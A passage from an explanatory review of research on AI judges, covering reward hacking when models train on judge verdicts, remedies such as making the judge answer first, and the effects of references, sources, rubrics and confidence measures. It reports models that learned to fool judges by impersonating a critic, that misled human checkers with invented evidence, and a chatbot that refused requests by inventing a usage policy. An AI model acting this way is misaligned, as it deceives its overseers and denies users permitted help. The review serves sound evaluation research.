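Judges that played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The table gives the false-positive rates for one run.

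| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three judges to agree barely improved on using Llama alone, because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted a wrong answer 47% of the time (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). This run was also the mildest of the three, which averaged 65%. The published figures imply that the panel accepted only 64% of correct answers after training, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right.

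The effect varied across judges. Llama's false-positive rate rose by only 9 points, while the model's own rose by 26. But using the panel as the reward increased the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14B judge, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### How wide can the gap get?

The pass-rate formula gives a limit. If *a* is the model's accuracy, subtracting it from the pass rate leaves

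gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR)

The first term is the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the correct answers that it rejects. The gap is widest when the judge accepts everything, which makes both rates 1 and the gap 1 − a. This limit follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and it means that less accurate models have more room for inflation. Zhou calculated the limit from accuracy before training.

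| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Limit | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

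A capable model's score has less room for inflation on easy questions because the model gives few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The judge may still miss the mistakes it does make. After training, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers that the 4B model gave with step-by-step reasoning. The same model's score would have more room for inflation on questions the model finds hard.

The judge's starting error rate matters too. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers before training, and its scores inflated less.

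### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy requires the judge to write down its own answer before it uses the candidate's, and to accept the candidate's only if the two match. A judge that has already written 41 for the picture problem only has to compare the two numbers to reject an answer of 31.

With this rule, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, about one answer, on the 128-question subset. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject when unsure, left the rate at 71.9%. The judge could see the candidate answer in both cases.

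Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which a judge that starts from the candidate answer tends to follow its reasoning and end up agreeing. The judge's false-positive rate supports this explanation. A judge that solved each problem independently would accept a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate couldn't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, so it can't have been solving them independently.

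The reply format may also have mattered. Zhou's standard prompt already told the judge to solve the problem independently, but asked it to reply with two scores followed by an explanation. If the recompute version kept this format, the judge probably gave its scores before writing any working. The remedy also replaced the judge's overall opinion with a check of whether two answers matched. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

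Zhou then trained the model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

### The judge has to be able to solve the problem

The 7% limit is low only because the judge was good at these problems. The same 4B model solved 93% of them when checking answers and 21% when writing the answers for training, presumably because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning during writing. Without that suppression, problems that are hard for the model being trained would often be hard for its judge too.

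In a separate test without training, a 1.7B model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge picked the one it rated best. Zhou measured the gap between how often the judge approved its pick and how often that program worked. When the judge committed to its own answer first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge but rose from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

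The same limit applies to much larger models. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for four small tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 scored them. Each round of the search produced eight programs, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next round. Two tasks were easy enough that the programs were correct from the start. For the other two, the table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs got high scores but failed hidden tests.

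| Task | Ordinary judging | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merge number ranges that touch or overlap | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Read written durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the winning program wrongly merged the range 1–2 with 3–4. Under ordinary judging, Opus found the faulty line, described what the line did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. In the second task, Opus's own solution accepted malformed text, so the search could get high scores by reproducing that fault.

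A developer can check for this beforehand by asking the judge to solve some tasks with known answers. Opus solved the ranges task in only one of three trial attempts, so the remedy's perfect result there may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times. As an ordinary judge, it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Neither model solved the durations task.

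The remedy doesn't seem to be widely used. Gozel checked 24 default judge set-ups in eight evaluation frameworks, and none has the judge produce its own answer before seeing the candidate answer. Nine tell the judge to work through the problem with the candidate answer already visible, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's test. The remedy also works only for answers that can be matched or tested, which excludes most essays and legal opinions.

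### Does it happen with larger models?

Zhou is the sole author and used small models, and the main result depends on a format that kept the models from reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 8.6 points in a single run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the inflation appeared in three of five runs.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw a similar failure at Google DeepMind with a larger model and ordinary reasoning. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Accuracy reached 77.3% when they trained the model on the correct answers instead.

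Training on the judge's verdicts taught the model some mathematics before it went wrong, but a developer without an answer key can't see when to stop. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A deliberately weakened judge failed sooner, and so did one that compared two solutions at a time.

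Adding a critic to argue against each solution raised the peak to 74.7% and largely prevented the later fall. The critic needed a word limit because in early tests it persuaded the judge with long objections.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots using scores from small judge models, then scored the results with a stronger model. When the small judges didn't reason before scoring, the scores they gave rose during training while the stronger model's fell. When they reasoned first, both sets of scores rose, so the training appeared to work.

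But one of the chatbots, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse the request, make up a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare its refusal appropriate. This trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a newer version of the Arena-Hard test. GPT-4.1 preferred the chatbot's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

### Do better judges hold up?

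Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which started with 33% accuracy. AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, measures the judge's skill before training. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

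| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

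Judges with higher AUCs were eventually fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69 across all 12 pairings. Within each family, the larger judge did better, but size was a poor predictor across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show. Even the best judge's false-positive rate roughly tripled.

None of this training clearly improved accuracy on new problems. In a control that used correct answers for training, the 1.5B model gained 5 points but the 0.5B model showed no clear gain, so the judge may not be the reason the smaller model failed to improve. The weakest judges presumably did cause its accuracy to fall to 2% or 9%, since it stayed at 32% in the control.

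Kenton and colleagues stress the gap between the judge and the trained model, and argue that the problem worsens when the judge is the weaker of the two. Wang tested whether this gap or the judge's own skill matters more. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B model than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B model, so if the gap mattered more, the 3B judge's false-positive rate should have risen no faster. But it rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge.

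This suggests that the judge's own skill matters more, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than the model being trained, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. The results therefore don't contradict Kenton and colleagues, who studied a weaker judge.

### Which errors spread to new questions?

Some of a judge's errors spread through training more easily than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A judge's preference for a form of answer spread much more easily. In all eight runs with judges that rewarded long answers, the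 models gave longer answers to new questions.

This fits Zhou's results. The trained model's wrong answers fooled judges on questions it hadn't seen in training, so it had presumably learned a convincing way of writing rather than a set of particular mistakes.

Training with a judge that doubts a whole category of correct answers can also make a model withhold answers it knows. In one experiment, a strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The trained model then said "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had known, none of which were in the training questions. When the researchers blocked that reply, it got 94% of them right. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, because the judges shared the doubt.

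### Training a model to convince people

People can be fooled in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually trains a model to score well with a reward model that imitates human ratings. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and experienced readers had three minutes to check each response. In the other, it wrote programs, which students could test for ten minutes. The model was rewarded when its programs passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

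Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but correctness barely changed. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the stories, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. A model trained on true correctness got better at the tasks and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

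The story results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models never saw the stories. The code also cut the stories so short that the model being trained lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. When they restored the text, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

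The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. When the text was cut again but the other changes were kept, accuracy rose little and the exploitation didn't return, so the missing text can't fully explain the exploitation.

Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. The experiment is therefore a fair test of an evaluator who can't check the facts, but a poor guide to how often ordinary training misleads people. The programming result seems more reliable. Its training code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics themselves would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

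## Does a reference answer or source document fix the problem?

A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that, based on them, the cost "could not be determined". In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) showed a judge this reply three times, and the judge found no error. When they added the passages, the same judge pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

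The reply sounds careful, and only the passages show that it is wrong. Giving a judge the source or a reference answer usually makes it more accurate. But some judges reject answers that match a reference they disagree with, and others follow references and records that are wrong. A correct reference also made the judge worse at evaluating news summaries.

### Four kinds of help

A reference answer specifies the correct answer, so the judge only has to compare. For the house question, the reference might be "$100 to $300 per square foot". A source document lets the judge check every claim in an answer, including details that the reference leaves out. An expert rubric lists what a good answer must contain, such as a price range and a warning that prices vary by region. Search lets the judge look up facts it lacks.

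These aids take very different amounts of expert time. Each finance reference in *No Free Labels* took about an hour to write. An expert also has to write the rubric for each question, but developers can reuse it for every model they test. When an assistant answers from retrieved passages, developers can give the judge the same passages without using any expert time.

Graders also need less expertise when they have a good reference. The two raters in *Beyond Case Law*, who weren't legal specialists, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 when they graded with the official answers. But nobody can write a reference for a question before a user asks it, so in live conversations a judge has to rely on sources, search or a general rubric.

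### Are judges too lenient without a reference?

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first measured how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer.

Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human annotations on a subset. The 85% figure is an extreme and doesn't show the typical effect. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before trusting a judge to work without them.

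*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests that judges are lenient because most responses look strong in isolation. In the paper's experiment, 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale.

A missing reference can also make a judge too strict. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, Claude Opus couldn't verify the figures and rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. Even with the key, the smaller Qwen3 14B accepted 10.3% of wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of correct ones.

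Whether a judge errs by being too lenient or too strict may depend on the prompt. A judge asked to rate quality might accept an unfamiliar figure, while one asked to look for unsupported claims might flag it.

### The source mattered more than the judge

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho gave three judges 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had checked against documents. Each judge saw the claims once without the documents and once with them.

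Giving the judges the documents raised their balanced accuracy from between 0.565 and 0.587 to between 0.775 and 0.795, where 0.5 is chance. Using a more expensive judge made much less difference. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the documents it scored only 0.012 higher.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because no judge can know what an unseen document contains. Still, it is a reason not to count on a better model to make up for a missing source.

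The source helped much less with long documents, apparently because the judge couldn't use the evidence at that length. On the summaries in HaluEval, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700.

An irrelevant source was worse than none. With passages from another question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 without any passages and 7.5 with the right ones. (A false alarm here means that the judge objects to something correct.)

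The judge found 90.8% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, compared with 92.7% when given the full source. It raised slightly more false alarms with the shorter text. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite them for each error it reported cut false alarms by 14% and barely reduced the number of errors found.

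Claim-by-claim checking may not need an LLM. Kumar and colleagues also used a small model that only decides whether one text follows from another, and combined its results across claims and pieces of evidence. On answers based on supplied passages or data, this checker found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But in another test it flagged 92% of correct summaries, because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

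The counts of errors found are less certain than the LLM-AggreFact scores, which come directly from human labels. A small language model decided whether each complaint pointed to a real error, and under a stricter matching rule the source no longer helped the judge find more errors.

Even with the right source, a judge can penalize harmless wording. In an example from *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the retrieved text supported a correct answer about a fictional dragon. A human gave the answer a 4, but the judge gave it a 1, the lowest score, apparently because it included an extra framing sentence.

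### What happens when a model acts on the feedback

False alarms do more damage when a model revises its answer to satisfy the judge. Kumar and colleagues tested this on instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. The initial answers met 84% of the requirements.

| Feedback before one revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the answer | 70% |
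| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Judge also sees the instructions | 88% |
| Exact list of failures from a program | 90% |

Feedback from the judge without access to the instructions made the answers worse because the model changed things that were already right. In a run on 300 of the answers, two more rounds of this feedback made them worse still.

Hiding the instructions completely is an extreme test. In a more realistic one, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length or wording, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points.

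### The predictions that failed

Kumar and colleagues based their study on cybernetics, the theory of how systems regulate themselves, and wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the thresholds they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction.

Three results clearly went the other way:

- Showing the judge the original sentence made it find fewer errors in translations from English into German and Russian.
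- Hiding the question made the judge better at spotting wrong short answers when it had no source.
- Asking the judge to restate the source before grading made it less accurate on summaries.

Most of the theory's numerical predictions failed, so I trust the measured benefit of a source much more than the explanation for it. The team kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when it wrote them. Still, it's a good sign that the team published 49 missed thresholds.

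### One acceptable answer or many

A reference can do harm when a question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in 632 sentences from news summaries, with and without the article and a correct human-written summary.

| The judge also sees | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
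| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

(The 95% follows from the other published figures.)

Giving the judge a reference summary along with the article more than doubled the share of correct sentences it flagged, probably because a summary leaves out most of the article. If an article says a fire started in a kitchen and injured three people, the reference might mention only the injuries. A judge that relies on the reference will then flag a correct sentence about the kitchen as unsupported.

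On short factual questions, the reference helped. On 500 pairs of answers from HaluEval, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without the source or the reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. The reference did better partly because a correct answer repeats it, which makes the answer easy to accept. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

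Each result comes from one dataset and one judge, although repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. Telling the judge that the reference is only one of many acceptable summaries might reduce the harm. The same problem could arise with legal opinions because, as Zubaer and colleagues note, adequate solutions to a case can differ substantially in wording.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

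*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges follow a reference answer that contradicts the knowledge from their training. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the researchers replaced the original reference, Shere Khan, with the actor Bing Russell.

The researchers wrote one answer to match each of the two references, then paired each answer with both references. A judge that follows its instructions should accept any answer that matches the reference in the prompt. But when the reference was "Bing Russell", GPT-4o rejected the answer "Bing Russell", and its explanation gave Shere Khan as the correct answer.

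The study used 13 judges and four sets of questions. In a random swap, the new reference was an answer of the same type from another question. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer as the new reference. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge. The table shows how often some of the judges rejected an answer that matched the swapped reference on general questions (NQ-Open) and science questions (SciQ).

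| Judge | General, random | General, plausible | Science, random | Science, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 28.8% | 86.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 19.3% | 67.9% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7% | 1.6% | 69.7% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.4% | 4.0% | 85.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

With the original references, GPT-4o rejected at most 6% of matching answers, so it could do the task. When the researchers swapped in a reference that agreed with what the judge had already learned, accuracy barely fell. This is good evidence that the errors were caused by references that contradicted what the judge had learned.

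Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in more capable models. Their conclusion holds as models get larger, but GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 hardly ever rejected an answer that matched the reference. They more often made the opposite mistake of accepting the original answer when it didn't match the reference. On science questions with random swaps, GPT-5 did this 8% of the time and the Qwen model 25%.

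Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the accuracy it lost on random swaps from 37 to 23 points on general questions and from 49 to 34 on science questions. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss on science questions to 66 points, because the extra reasoning drew on its training rather than the reference.

These rejections may not all be mistakes. A judge that rejects Bing Russell breaks the grading rules, but it is right about the book. If a few references in a test are wrong, a judge that sometimes overrules them could make the scores more accurate.

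The worry is that a judge with outdated knowledge will reject a correct new answer. The study is fairly reassuring on this point, because judges followed swapped references more closely on questions about rapidly changing facts, where their beliefs were presumably weaker. They departed from the references most on long-settled facts, where a reference that contradicts a strong belief is more likely to be wrong.

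### When the judge trusts a wrong reference

References are wrong often enough to matter. GPT-4 produced faulty reference answers for MT-Bench. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) cite a clinical benchmark built with the help of LLMs in which at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute.

Judges readily follow some wrong references. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on the values that AI agents enter when they use software tools. When the researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one, the share of correct values that four judges accepted on two benchmarks fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and the share of wrong values they accepted rose by 20 to 58 points.

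This seems to contradict *Judging Against the Reference*, but the judges probably had no strong priors about these values. A model can name Mowgli's enemy without a reference, but not a customer's booking number. The references came from the agent's full history and, when they were right, still made every judge better at separating correct values from wrong ones.

Records can mislead a judge just by being incomplete. Shah and colleagues tested judges on the documents that define internet standards, some of which have been replaced by newer ones. Each judge had to notice that an answer cited a replaced document. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, but not the sentence announcing the replacement. Some prompts also included an official-looking record of replacements, but the researchers had removed half the entries. The table shows how many of the 24 missing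 replacements each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The record listed the replaced documents as still in force, and the judges mostly followed it over the evidence. Wording the entry as "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the errors the record had made them miss, but Gemma did not. The warning also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

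With a complete record, the judges caught nearly every replaced document, but a simple program that looks up each document in the record would catch them too. A judge improves on that program only when it notices what is missing from the record, and the judges were much less likely to do this when given an authoritative record.

### Does search help?

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) compared judges with and without three retrieved passages on four sets of factual questions. These results are for Qwen 14B judging answers from a small Qwen model and a much larger Llama model.

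| Questions | Qwen 8B's answers: no search | Qwen 8B's answers: search | Llama 70B's answers: no search | Llama 70B's answers: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 86% | 78% | 82% |
| NQ-Open | 61% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| PopQA | 65% | 88% | 66% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 67% | 78% | 67% | 72% |

Search improved the verdicts in every case. The largest gain in the study was 44 points, for a Qwen 8B judge on PopQA. Without search, Qwen 14B was almost equally accurate on the larger and smaller models' answers, but search helped it only about half as much on the larger model's answers.

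The larger model may make most of its mistakes on questions where the right evidence is hard to find. Its wrong answers may also be closer to the truth, so a passage on the right subject can appear to support them. Either problem would limit how much search helps in judging the strongest models, whose answers are the hardest to check.

Search is the easiest aid to scale because it doesn't need an expert for each question. But no expert has checked what it finds, and the tests with irrelevant passages and incomplete records suggest that a bad result can make the judge perform worse than it would with no result.

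### What a rubric can't fix

An expert rubric lists what to look for, but the judge still has to decide whether the answer contains it. Most of the judges in QEDBENCH scored answers too high, even with rubrics that experts had refined.

Different judges also tend to misapply a rubric in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On 92 verdicts that Jev got wrong, three LLM judges repeated its mistake 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

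Combining the three judges by taking their middle verdict didn't solve this. The middle verdict never beat the best single judge on any of the study's datasets, and on one set of essays it was 12.8 points less accurate. The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best one after seeing the results.

A general rubric, which applies to every conversation, takes less expert time to write but can create work later. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, used judges to monitor its products for problems with safety, tone and teaching quality. At first, only 0.6% of the flags were real problems, so analysts had to read more than 160 flags, on average, to find one real problem.

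The company softened the rubrics, chose a suitable judge model for each check, and flagged a reply only if every repeated run failed it. The share of flags that were real problems rose to 49%. The new set-up also caught every case in a synthetic set of very serious failures.

Because MagicSchool made all three changes together, the headline figures don't show how much the softer rubrics contributed. Softening a rubric and requiring every run to agree also risks missing milder failures, and a test with very serious failures can't show how many are now missed.

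## Can a judge's confidence be made trustworthy?

A judge's confidence can help decide which verdicts to recheck, provided someone has tested it on similar questions. In a live test by Li and colleagues, a cheap judge that passed its low-confidence verdicts to GPT-6 matched GPT-6's accuracy at three quarters of the cost. But confidence is less reliable when the wrong answer is more polished than the right one, and a second judge often makes the same mistake as the first.

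### What a threshold has to do

The usual plan is to accept verdicts above some confidence level and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, and the 700 with at least 90% confidence are accepted. If 95% of those 700 are right, 35 errors are accepted, but if only 75% are right, 175 are. Even a perfect reviewer can't correct these errors, because the reviewer sees only the other 300 verdicts. The judge's output doesn't show how many of the accepted verdicts are wrong, so someone has to check a sample of them.

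For the plan to work, right verdicts need higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures how often this is true when each right verdict is paired with each wrong one. Suppose a judge gives three right verdicts, at 95%, 90% and 80% confidence, and two wrong ones, at 85% and 60%. The right verdict has higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Calibration matters too, because it lets the user estimate how many of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. If verdicts at 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, a developer with enough labelled answers can relabel 95% as 75%. This rescaling keeps the verdicts in the same order, so it can't raise the AUROC. If a judge is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts, the developer needs another way to tell them apart.

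### Checking the judge's working

Qi and colleagues, at the recruitment company Indeed, look for that sign in the judge's written reasoning. Their method, VERDI, is for judges that check claims against a source. The prompt tells the judge to:

- list the claims in the answer,
- look for evidence for each one and label it verified, fabricated or impossible to check,
- combine the labels into a verdict.

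A program then scores the finished reasoning without running the judge again. It measures how many steps agree with the final verdict, how one-sided the claim labels are, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. It also counts words, hedges, negations and quotations. A simple statistical model, fitted on verdicts already marked right or wrong, turns these seven measurements into a probability.

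The idea is that a mistaken judge often contradicts itself before reaching its verdict. On one of Indeed's own tasks, an average of 92.5% of the judge's steps agreed with the verdict when it was right, compared with 68.5% when it was wrong. The table compares VERDI's AUROC with that of the token probabilities.

| Judge | Test | Token probabilities | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | News summaries | 0.371 | 0.717 |
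| GPT-4.1 mini | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Scientific claims | 0.511 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | News summaries | 0.373 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | News summaries | 0.325 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 0.479 | 0.560 |

GPT-4.1 mini's token probabilities did badly because nearly all were above 0.999. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones. In four of the six combinations of three Qwen models and two tests, the average probability was higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones.

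The comparison favours VERDI because, unlike the token probabilities, it was trained on labelled examples. Qwen3.5 27B's token probabilities have an AUROC of 0.325 on news summaries, so reversing the ranking and trusting its least probable verdicts most would give 0.675, slightly better than VERDI. But a developer would need labels to know that the ranking should be reversed, and on the Wikipedia claims reversing it would give only 0.521.

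VERDI looks useful for deciding which verdicts people should review. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge on three of Indeed's tasks, flagging 18% to 23% of the verdicts caught 71% to 88% of the errors. Qi and colleagues seem to have picked the best cut-off after seeing the results, so a new user should expect somewhat worse results.

The method misses errors in which the judge misreads the evidence and then reasons consistently from that misreading. In 59% of the errors on the Wikipedia claims, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the wrong verdict.

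It can also count against a sound verdict. In the paper's example, a generated text makes three claims about a job seeker. The judge verifies two, but finds nothing in the CV about the third, that the person led a team of 12. It correctly fails the text, because one fabricated claim is enough. Yet two of its three steps point the other way, so its reasoning looks inconsistent. (The paper scores the agreement as two thirds, but by its own definition it should be one third.)

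VERDI doesn't work for pairwise comparison, and it did worse than chance at detecting exaggerated promises, where the judge has less evidence to check.

### Reading the judge's activations

A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. These may contain signs of doubt that don't appear in the written verdict. Radharapu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations from a middle layer of a judge model, taken at the last token of its output. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the probability that the verdict is right.

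The probes were trained on 4,000 labelled examples. The penalty was the squared gap between the probe's estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the probe gives 0.9 and the verdict is right, the penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the verdict is wrong, the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81, so a confident estimate is penalised heavily when the verdict is wrong.

The table compares the probes with stated confidence for four judges. ECE is in percentage points.

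| Judge | JudgeBench ECE: stated | JudgeBench ECE: probe | RewardBench ECE: stated | RewardBench ECE: probe | JudgeBench AUROC: stated | JudgeBench AUROC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 18.8 | 11.9 | 3.8 | 14.5 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 14.5 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 10.7 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.7 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

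On JudgeBench, the probes cut calibration error by more than a third for three of the four judges, but on the easier RewardBench they made calibration worse for all four. The probes need only one run of the judge, while vote counting needs ten.

Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative, and suggest that this caution is valuable in medicine or law, where accepting a wrong answer can cause serious harm. The caution may instead arise because the probes partly learned how often judges were right on the training questions. Across the eight judges in the study, average accuracy was 63% on the human-preference half of the training questions, 67% on JudgeBench and 86% on RewardBench. A probe that had learned to predict about 65% accuracy would look well calibrated on JudgeBench and much too cautious on RewardBench.

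Measured by AUROC, the probes were barely better than stated confidence at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so most of the gain on JudgeBench came from confidence scores that were closer to the judge's actual accuracy. A developer who only wants to know which verdicts to review would gain little from the probes. Probes also need access to the judge's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their leading models.

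### Letting one model weigh the others

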